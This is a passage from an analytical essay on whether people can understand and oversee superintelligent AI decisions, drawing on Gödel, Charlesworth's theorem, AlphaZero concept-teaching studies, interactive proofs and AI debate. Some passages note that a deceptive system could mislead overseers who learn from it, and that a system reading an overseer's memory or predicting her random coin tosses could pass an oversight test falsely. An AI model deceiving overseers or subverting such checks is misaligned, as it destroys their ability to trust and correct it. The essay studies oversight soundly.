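This scale also cannot measure how far a superintelligence is from humanity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that an IQ score compares a person with a sample of people at the same stage of development, and that no such sample exists for AI systems. Computer programs can do well on IQ tests, but Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, note that the tests measure narrow abilities, which predict performance on a broad range of tasks in people but may not in machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, raise a similar objection to judging machine intelligence by success at specific tasks such as chess.

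Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose a test that would score people, animals and machines by their average performance in many environments, using a mathematical measure of each environment's complexity. This would provide the common scale that IQ lacks. But it would measure what a system can do, and people often understand solutions they could not have found. Yampolskiy has proposed a measure closer to his purpose, the minimum intelligence someone needs to understand or develop an algorithm. To use it here, he would have to show that some decision requires more intelligence to understand than any person has, and he cannot show that with the IQ scale.

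### Weaker and stronger machines

Computer scientists have proved that some types of machine cannot solve problems that others can. Here, a language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises a language if it can distinguish the strings in the set from all others. The simplest type, a finite automaton, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It cannot recognise the language of strings made up of any number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets, because a string may contain more opening brackets than the machine has states to count them. A pushdown automaton, which can also store symbols in a stack, recognises this language but not some more complicated ones.

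Yampolskiy argues that people stand in a similar relation to a superintelligence. A person can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to have unlimited memory by comparison.

The proofs, however, depend on strings of unlimited length. If no string has more than a billion opening brackets, a finite automaton with a few billion states can recognise all the correct ones. A superintelligence would also have finite memory, so strictly speaking it too would be a finite automaton, though a very large one. The difference between it and a person would be one of size, so the theorems about classes of machine would not apply.

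Alan Turing modelled the abstract computing machine he defined in 1936 on a person writing symbols in the squares of a child's arithmetic book. A person with enough time and paper can therefore carry out any computation that a computer can. Yampolskiy accepts this but still says that people and superintelligent systems are not in the same class of automata, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are".

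This concession makes the claim one about practice. In his paper on controllability, Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI and distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he is aiming for the first. A comparison of memory sizes can at most support the second, and how strongly depends on how much work a particular explanation requires.

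He also mentions hypercomputation, the theoretical study of machines that could compute things no Turing machine can. A superintelligence that could do this would differ in kind from a person working with paper. But nobody knows how to build one, and his argument does not assume that anyone will.

### Gödel's theorem and unprovable conjectures

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check every step of a proof. If a formal system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is at least one arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Either that statement or its negation is true, so the system leaves some truth unproved.

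Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions to conjectures about whole numbers, and explanations to proofs of those conjectures. Since some true conjectures are unprovable, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping does not preserve the meaning of the decisions, but considers it useful for showing impossibility.

That admission undermines the argument. Anyone can number an AI's decisions and pair each one with a conjecture. One scheme might pair a loan approval with 1 + 1 = 2, and another might pair the same approval with an unprovable statement, but neither choice would make the approval easier or harder to explain. The argument works only if proving the conjecture would also explain the decision, and the mapping does not guarantee that.

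Even for decisions that really are about mathematics, "unprovable" means unprovable in a particular system. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always eventually reach zero. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove this if it is consistent. Set theory can, and mathematicians understand the proof. If a conjecture had no proof in any system that anyone had reason to accept, the superintelligence would have no proof of it either, so there would be no proof that people failed to understand.

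The theorem also limits only justification. A computer reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and a list of those steps, however long, is a causal explanation. Logic has an exact counterpart. Whenever a program halts on a given input, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the proof can go through the computation step by step. Charlesworth (2014) uses this standard result in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. Incompleteness therefore never prevents a proof that a system, given a certain input, produced a certain answer.

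Suppose someone asks an AI whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it answers yes. Nobody has proved or disproved this claim, known as Goldbach's conjecture. It might be unprovable in the usual axiom systems, and then nobody could use a proof in those systems to justify the answer. The record of the computation would still show exactly how the AI reached its answer.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel used his incompleteness theorems to argue that either no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular true arithmetical statement that the mind can never master. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, replies that this argument requires people to reason only by formal rules and never contradict themselves. In a typical formal system, a single contradiction is enough to prove every statement,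 so the argument fails if people are even slightly inconsistent. Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants misestimated magnitudes by roughly 30,000 per cent. Such mistakes cast doubt on people as overseers, but they also mean that Gödel's theorem cannot show where the limits of human understanding lie.

### Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

Yampolskiy also cites Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem, first published in 2006, which allows for mistakes. It concerns halting problems, the problems of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Many mathematical questions take this form. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and it runs forever if and only if the theorem is true.

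The Comprehensibility Theorem compares an agent A with a piece of software S. The agent can be a person, a robot, or a group of people with computers. S tries to solve halting problems, and both A and S may make mistakes. The theorem applies if A can correctly prove certain things about S:

- for every program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it
- for every program that S gives an answer about, what the answer is, if a proof exists
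- that whatever S produces in response to a halting problem is an attempt to answer it

A must also be able to draw a few simple conclusions from these facts. Under the theorem, if A meets all these conditions, A can prove that S lacks A's capability for solving halting problems, meaning that A can settle at least one such problem correctly and prove that S does not.

The idea of the proof is to build a program D that asks S whether D itself will halt, and then does the opposite:

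1. If S answers that D halts, D runs forever. If S answers that D runs forever, D halts. If S never answers, D waits forever.
2. S therefore never gives a correct answer about D.
3. If S gives a wrong answer, A can prove which answer it was and that it was wrong, so A knows that the other answer is correct.
4. If S never answers, A can prove that S gives no wrong answer about D. This is possible only if D runs forever, so A again has the correct answer.

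The informal version of this argument comes close to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", so Charlesworth's actual proof uses formal proofs and precisely defined programs.

Suppose that S is an exact simulation of A. S then has all of A's capability, so A cannot correctly prove otherwise. A therefore cannot meet all the conditions for proving things about S. Calling this a limit on understanding requires a further assumption, which Charlesworth calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. The thesis is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires, among other things, the ability to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. If it is, no agent can fully understand itself in this deductive sense. Charlesworth later argued for a related limit, that either human thinking is not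 a computation, or people have a blind spot about understanding it, or both. This limit applies to any finite group of people as well as to individuals.

Yampolskiy infers that a system that does not understand itself could not explain itself, but this does not follow for individual decisions. A chess program can show that its queen sacrifice forces checkmate even if it cannot prove every fact about its own halting behaviour.

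Charlesworth says that the theorem appears to restrict only an agent's understanding of itself, but it also has a consequence for a superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence S can solve every halting problem that a group of people can. The group then cannot prove that S lacks the group's capability, so it cannot meet all the conditions for proving things about S. This limits what people can deduce about a system at least as capable as they are, and better tools would not remove the limit as long as the system remained at least as capable as the people using them.

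The limit is very narrow, though. The proof guarantees a gap only in how S responds to D, a program built to defeat S. If S did give an answer about D, a group with unlimited time could trace the computation and show that the answer was wrong. For such a group, the gap remains only if S never answers, in which case there is no decision to explain.

### k-incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy takes another idea from a 1998 paper by Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, who wanted a formal measure of how hard a good explanation is to learn. They call a string k-incomprehensible, with a higher k for strings that are harder to comprehend. The measure differs from Kolmogorov complexity and from the usual measures of computation time. According to the passage Yampolskiy quotes, no program can compute k for every string, but a program can check whether a string is comprehensible at a given k.

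This is a better starting point than IQ because it describes the material rather than a person's rank among other people. But Yampolskiy doesn't identify a value of k that people cannot reach, or a decision that exceeds it. The measure also concerns discovering an explanation, which can be much harder than following one. Someone who sees a thousand digits from far along the decimal expansion of pi will probably think they are random. If a mathematician tells her what they are and where they begin, she understands the pattern immediately. An overseer who receives an explanation from an AI is in a similar position, since the AI has already done the search.

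### Questions closed to the human mind

*Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?* (Boudry, 2017) describes the New Mysterians, a group of thinkers that includes the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They argue that human brains are not equipped to solve some problems, just as a dog's brain is not equipped to understand prime numbers. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside the abilities that evolution happened to give them. The New Mysterians say it is arrogant to deny that such mysteries exist.

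The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this view in most detail. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. His examples for humans are the relation between mind and body, the nature of the self, and free will. He believes all of these have ordinary scientific answers, which a different type of mind might find easy.

The most intuitive argument for closure compares humans with animals. Daniel Dennett objected that a monkey can understand neither questions about electrons nor the answers, whereas human language lets people understand questions about consciousness or free will. *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) defends McGinn against this objection and a similar one by Uriah Kriegel. It distinguishes closure that involves language from closure that does not, and argues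 that an analogy with the second kind survives both objections.

Even if that defence succeeds, it shows only that human closure is possible. Unlike dogs, people have writing, mathematics and deliberate teaching, and the analogy does not show how far these can extend human understanding.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two limits. Representational closure means people cannot form a true theory of something. Psychological closure means they cannot get an intuitive grasp of the theory. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists can write down the equations and use them to make extremely accurate predictions, but many say they cannot picture what the equations describe. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments support only psychological closure, although he claims representational closure.

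Vlerick (2014) adds in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that arguments from the limits of the brain often fail to distinguish between a mind with aids and one without them. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can detect it and measure its wavelength with instruments. Concepts and notation may extend thought in a similar way.

Premise 3 could survive these objections if complete understanding includes an intuitive grasp, because a superintelligence might well have accurate explanations that nobody grasps intuitively. But an overseer might not need that kind of grasp, since physicists can design and check electronic devices without picturing what happens to an electron. Having a written account is not enough, however. People can already store and copy all of a network's weights without being able to predict what it will do. An overseer must be able to use the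 account to answer questions, such as what would have changed the decision or when the system is likely to fail. The arguments for cognitive closure do not show that people would be unable to do this.

The usual examples of closure also involve questions that people have failed to answer on their own. A superintelligence that knew an answer could try to teach it, adjusting the lesson each time its students failed. Philosophers' failure to solve the problem of consciousness is therefore weak evidence about whether they could understand a solution someone else gave them. If the best teaching repeatedly failed, that would be much stronger evidence for closure than an analogy with dogs.

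### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his argument draws on computing. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory, so no more powerful type of ordinary computer is left to invent. Deutsch thinks people are similarly universal in creating and understanding explanations. If they think too slowly or forget too much to follow an explanation, he thinks they can use technology to overcome the problem.

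Being able to carry out any computation does not prove that people can understand everything. Someone who carries out a program with pencil and paper performs every step but may have no idea what the program is for, as with the page of code for perfect chess. Deutsch would say that people also invent concepts that make sense of such steps, and there are many examples in the history of science. But those examples are all explanations that people have managed to find, so they cannot rule out explanations that people are unable to find.

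Time is a more immediate limit. A person who carried out one step of a computation every second, eight hours a day, for fifty years would complete about 526 million steps. A single modern AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations in a second, nearly two million times as many. The person could let a computer carry out the steps, but could understand what they achieved only if a much shorter description of them existed.

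Reading also takes too long. At Suzuki and Wang's rate of seven years for a small language model, a network with a trillion weights would take about a thousand years to read. Notes would help a reader who forgot the beginning, but consulting them would take even more time.

An explanation might also exceed every human mind because it takes too long to learn. Suppose that each idea in it is simple for someone who knows the previous one, but the whole sequence takes 200 years to learn. Nobody would live long enough to reach the end. Teachers have often shortened long courses of study. Calculus was new research in the 1660s, and many teenagers now learn it at school. Nobody knows whether teachers could shorten every sequence enough, and Deutsch's argument does not settle the question.

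Charlesworth could reply that people may one day live much longer or add memory to their brains. His definition of an agent includes people with surgically implanted memory chips, whereas Yampolskiy says at one point that he is comparing superintelligence with "unaugmented humans". Part of the disagreement is therefore about who counts as human. Both could be right if nobody alive today could understand a decision, but people with better memories and longer lives could.

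Yudkowsky's "cognitive uncontainability" is a limit that depends on what people currently know. An agent is uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible options in their minds. In the stronger form, the agent can use facts that people have not discovered, so they would not expect its plan to work even if they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines someone from the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth would cool a house. That person might think of diverting a stream through the living room but not of air conditioning. Even a complete blueprint would be little help to someone who did not know about electricity or how pressure affects the temperature of a gas.

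Human minds can understand air conditioning, as repair technicians do. Uncontainability therefore does not establish premise 3, though it does support Yampolskiy's claim that people cannot predict a superintelligence. It also matters for oversight, because a tenth-century official who had to approve the blueprint would first have needed to learn physics that took people many centuries to discover.

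### Four limits on understanding

When Yampolskiy says that no human can completely understand an explanation, he could mean four different things:

| Who cannot understand the account | What his arguments establish |
|---|---|
| One person without aids | True of many accounts, because of limited memory |
| One person with notes, software and AI tools | True if the account stays too long or too difficult even after the best available simplification |
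| A research community working for decades | Not established, though some accounts may be too long even for a community |
| Anyone, after any possible human effort | Not established for any decision that a system actually makes |

The limit on what a person can understand without aids is real, but it has little to do with superintelligence because an overseer would hardly ever work without them. Most people cannot multiply two 20-digit numbers in their heads, yet they can understand and check the calculation on paper. Arguments that count states or cite the figure of seven items in short-term memory apply mainly to people working without aids.

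For a person with tools, the result depends on premise 1. Software can search a record of a trillion steps, and an AI assistant can summarise it, but the person still has to learn the result in a limited number of hours. She will fail to understand a decision that depends on billions of separate details that nobody can summarise without losing something important, but she may understand one that depends on a few rules and a small number of facts, even if the system is enormous. The most plausible version of premise 3 is that some decisions depend on too many such details for anyone to understand, but the arguments from IQ and classes of machine do not show which decisions these are.

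A research community can divide the work of understanding a proof and pass on what it learns. Fermat stated his last theorem in 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Mathematicians in Fermat's time could not have followed the proof, because it uses several branches of mathematics that did not yet exist. Anyone who had declared such a proof beyond the human mind would have been wrong, but it took more than 350 years to show this. Communities also make mistakes. Mathematicians widely accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map until one of them found the error in 1890.

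Yampolskiy's definition requires a single person to understand an explanation completely, which creates a problem when the work of understanding is divided. If a thousand specialists each understand a thousandth of an explanation, it may still be incomprehensible in his sense. Large organisations run airliners and power stations on divided knowledge, so failing the definition does not by itself make oversight impossible. But a harmful effect might arise from how the parts interact, and someone would have to understand the connections well enough to notice it. Long proofs that mathematicians check with computers raise a similar issue.

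The claim that no possible human effort could explain a decision is far stronger, because proving it would require ruling out every future concept, notation and method of teaching. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes about whether safe AI is possible, Yudkowsky similarly warns that calling something impossible covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and that one counterexample refutes it. Gödel's theorem does not establish that a decision is beyond all human effort, because it still allows the causal history of every computed decision to be proved. Charlesworth's theorem guarantees a gap only for a specially constructed program. Cognitive closure might cover real decisions, but its defenders have shown only that it is possible.

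Premise 4 does not require a limit this strong, however, because overseers usually have to act before a research community could finish its work. If a system recommends disconnecting part of a power grid within ten minutes, an explanation that takes ten years to understand cannot help the operator decide. It could still help investigators learn later why the system made the recommendation, and help engineers prevent a failure from recurring.

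## Teaching people what a superhuman system knows

Programs now play some board games far better than any person, so these games offer a way to find out whether people can learn from a system that has already surpassed them, which the arguments about cognitive closure do not settle. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. No human has exceeded 3,900, and a person with that rating could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

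An earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people still don't understand the general concept behind the move. But one puzzling move is weak evidence for premise 3, because AlphaGo played it without teaching people the concept behind it.

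### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a related program, combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that follows promising sequences of moves. It learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network's internal states.

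The overlap may shrink in the parts of a network closest to its decisions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in its deeper layers. The deeper layers might still be comprehensible, since they could represent ideas that people are able to learn but have not yet named.

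Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a learner can use to solve a task, and assume that AlphaZero represents each one as a direction in its internal state. They searched for these directions in three steps:

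1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. A disagreement suggests that the position depends on something the network learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences it rated lower.
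3. They looked for a list of weights, v, that would give the internal states z in the preferred sequence a higher score, v · z, than those in the inferior ones. They chose the list with the smallest total size, ignoring signs, which sets most of the weights to zero.

Suppose an internal state consisted of only three numbers, with values of 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 3 and 4 after an inferior one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the first state a score of 5 and the second a score of 3, so the second number may represent what the plan achieves. The real calculation compared many states along each sequence of moves, in layers with up to 16,384 numbers. The researchers also reversed the comparison to find plans that work by preventing something.

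### What the filters removed

This search produced many candidates, but some were familiar ideas and others were patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to select concepts for the grandmasters.

The researchers first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on these examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples raised performance as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

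The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran games played by AlphaZero and by human grandmasters through the network and recorded its internal states. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the states in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This measures novelty inside the network, so it can't prove that no player ever had the same idea.

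The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

The filtering does not show whether people could have learned the other 983, because no person took part in it. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 per cent to the rule that a student must start below 20 per cent agreement. They do not report how many candidates failed because no suitable student existed and how many because the student did not improve. Many may not have been useful concepts. But the filter would also have removed any concepts too difficult for the student, which are the most relevant to premise 3. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

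### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions, in the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and the concepts differed between players. They first solved the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept, so the players had to infer it from the examples.

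The researchers counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution. At each stage, they also asked the players to summarise their thinking.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

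Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the scores they report imply 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain very unlikely to be chance. That standard error looks too small. If ten of the 13 scores changed by at least one whole puzzle, and two of those ten fell, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The gain is still statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if one treats the concepts as independent, but the scores came from only four people.

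A more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group, such as players who attempted both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions, or after studying solutions to unrelated puzzles. Without such a group, practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. They acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with world-class players, who look for such moves anyway, and call the study a proof of concept.

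### A bishop that moves twice

One of the puzzles shows what a player could learn. On the ninth move, White had to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, which follows the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5. Black can drive the bishop away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and in AlphaZero's calculation the bishop then retreats to e3, the grandmaster's original choice.

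The seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's pawn on h6 instead of h7. Black then moves the king to that side of the board, and a few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. By the standard values, White loses nine points of material and gains six, but White has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

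This short explanation is good because it identifies the one difference that matters between AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's, as the counterfactual about debt did for the loan, and because a player can test it by moving the pawn back and analysing the position again. However, it justifies the move without explaining what caused AlphaZero to choose it.

The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of the four new ones after the lesson. The grandmaster could also give reasons for AlphaZero's queen move to d2 in another of these puzzles. The queen stops a black knight from reaching an important square, protects a pawn, and supports a later pawn advance near White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

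Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common or why AlphaZero would treat them as one concept. They found statistical links between the concept and familiar ideas, such as gaining space and recapturing material, but these links don't define it. The player apparently learned to recognise some uses of a concept that nobody has fully put into words. That is far more than a dog could learn about prime numbers, but it falls short of the complete understanding in Yampolskiy's definition.

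### What the lessons mean for premise 3

The results count against the idea that knowledge becomes incomprehensible as soon as it exceeds what any human knows. Each player apparently learned some of this knowledge from about a dozen worked examples. But premise 3 concerns only certain decisions, and teaching people some concepts cannot show that they could learn all of them.

The players also started very close to what they had to learn. Schut and colleagues chose champions because the concepts might fall within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the things a learner can do with help but not alone. Most of the ideas were familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in new ways. A superintelligence in science or politics might rely on ideas several steps beyond what any expert understands.

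AlphaZero's strength also comes partly from calculation. Schut and colleagues distinguish superhuman knowledge from computing power and study only the knowledge. If a move is best only because of millions of calculated variations that share no idea, this kind of lesson can't teach people why it is best. The same problem applies to the one-page program for perfect chess.

Chess is also an unusually favourable subject because its rules never change, every game has a definite result, and strong programs can check any move. The players' task was to find the move AlphaZero would choose, which works as a test because AlphaZero is known to be good at chess. In a decision about a drug or a power grid, learning to agree with the system would not help an overseer notice when it was wrong. If the system were deceptive, an overseer who learned well from it might come to believe the deception.

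### Human Go after AlphaGo

Thousands of Go players have studied with superhuman programs for years. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined seven decades of decisions by professional players. According to Scientific American, the quality of these decisions stayed fairly constant for 66 years and began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good play than familiar ones, on average. Afterwards, according to the review *Computers and chess masters*, greater novelty was associated with better decisions.

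A comparison over time cannot by itself show that the programs caused the change, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. The review describes stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues found that quality began to rise when a free program of this type appeared in early 2017. The gain exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Young players gained considerably more than older ones. In a separate natural experiment, Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is the kind of comparison the chess study lacks, although military service could have affected the players' game in other ways.

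These studies provide less evidence about whether players learned the reasons for moves or copied them. There are clear signs of copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human matches, human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often after 2017. One hypothesis is that players copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes an analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which found that players made better decisions when they used strategies that AI had suggested. They could have improved by either memorising the strategies or understanding them.

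The rise in novelty does not show that players learned the reasons behind the new moves. If a move counts as new because no human had played it before, the first professional to copy it from a program is counted as having played a new move. Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur, but a player who has memorised a sequence without understanding it will struggle once the opponent departs from it. A better test would give players unfamiliar positions and ask them to explain their choices. The chess study came closer to this by testing four players on new puzzles and asking them to summarise their thinking. It is therefore somewhat better evidence that people can learn reasons, but much weaker evidence that the machine caused the improvement.

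The difference between learning and copying is crucial for an overseer. A professional player who copies a good opening from a program plays better, but cannot tell when the program recommends a bad one.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because Schut and colleagues had no words for the concepts. Describing them in existing terms would have made new ideas sound like old ones. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the chess study, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and for human concepts that machines represent differently.

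They argue that a useful word has to leave out most detail without becoming vague. "House" is useful because it applies to many buildings and combines with other words, as in "houseboat". A complete record of a network's calculation is too specific to apply anywhere else, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to predict much. New words could also reduce mislabelling. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment-M", M for machine, would remind researchers that the network's category may differ from the human one.

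Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, in response to the suggestion that larger models will come to share human ones. They also respond to those who want an exhaustive map of a network's parts by pointing out that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not properly understand how it works. The worm example supports Yampolskiy's view that people can have a complete account of something without understanding it.

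Their answer to another objection is less favourable to him. Critics say existing language is enough because people can describe a new idea by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be too long to use conveniently. If so, new words would save time and memory but would not let people understand ideas they otherwise couldn't. Those savings could still determine whether an overseer finishes an explanation in time.

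Hewitt and colleagues say that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that a new word succeeds only if the learner can grasp the concept. New words therefore would not help with an explanation that takes longer than a lifetime to learn, unless they also reduced the time needed to learn it.

The researchers tested their proposal on language models, which represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added new words to a model and trained only their embeddings. They used examples of preferred and rejected answers to teach the model one word for a required length and another for variety. Putting these words in a prompt let them control the length and variety of the model's answers. A third word stood for what the model treats as a good answer, and they used it to study which answers the model favoured.

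Length and variety are human concepts, so the first two words taught the machine something people already understood. The third comes closer to what premise 3 requires, but no group of people was asked to learn it and apply it to new cases. The grandmasters did that with AlphaZero's concepts, even though they had no words for them.

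## Checking a decision without understanding it

A grandmaster who wants to play like AlphaZero has to learn some of the ideas behind its moves, but an overseer who only approves or rejects decisions may need to understand less. People often check results they could not have found, and sometimes results whose reasons they cannot follow. This counts against premise 4, the claim that people cannot oversee what they do not understand.

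### Finding and checking

Suppose a computer factors 8,051 as 83 × 97. One multiplication can check this: 100 × 83 is 8,300, and subtracting 3 × 83 leaves 8,051. Finding the factors takes longer. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order reaches 83 on the 23rd attempt. A cleverer person might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7).

The equation 83 × 97 = 8051 proves that 83 divides 8051, but it doesn't show which method the computer used to find the factors. Factoring a number takes more work than checking the factors, and the difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Nobody knows a practical way to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on an ordinary computer, but a phone can multiply two 300-digit numbers almost instantly.

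A school can check that a proposed timetable has no clashes without knowing how the software found it. But if the software reports that no such timetable exists, the school has nothing to check, and trying every alternative may be impossible.

### An interactive proof

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to check one claim of this kind, that two graphs are not isomorphic, by asking questions. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic, or the same apart from how they are drawn, if you can match their points so that the lines match too. One such matching proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not seems to require ruling out every possible matching of their points, and two graphs of 100 points each have about 10^158 of these.

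Take two small graphs. Graph A is a ring of six points, and graph B is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, with two lines at each point. An overseer who could not see the difference could test a system that claims to see it:

1. She tosses a coin in secret and picks A for heads or B for tails.
2. She shuffles the points of that graph at random, redraws it, and shows the system only the new drawing.
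3. The system tells her which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ, a capable system can answer correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, the new drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so even a superintelligence can only guess. A cheat has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving one round, a 1 in 4 chance of surviving two, and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of surviving 20.

After 20 correct answers, the overseer has very strong evidence that the graphs differ, though she may still have no idea how. She needs to understand the test but not the system or its reasons, so premise 4 is false for decisions like this one. The test is reliable only if she keeps the coin tosses secret. A system that could read her computer's memory or predict its random numbers would pass every round even if the graphs were identical.

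Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube, even though the computation may take an astronomically long time. These problems include working out who wins many board games on boards of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves. But to use the general method, an overseer must first put her question in exact mathematical form, and the system may have to do an enormous amount of work to answer it.

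### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei adapted this idea to ordinary questions in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give competing answers and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

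Suppose one debater claims that White can force a win from a chess position, and the other denies it. The first names White's best move, the second names Black's best reply, and they continue until the game ends. If the players have 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns, there are about 10^118 possible games. The judge reads only one of them and needs to know only the rules. If both debaters play perfectly, the result of that game settles the claim.

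Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under optimal play, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class that Shamir's theorem covers, while a judge who reads a single unchallenged argument can settle only questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs.

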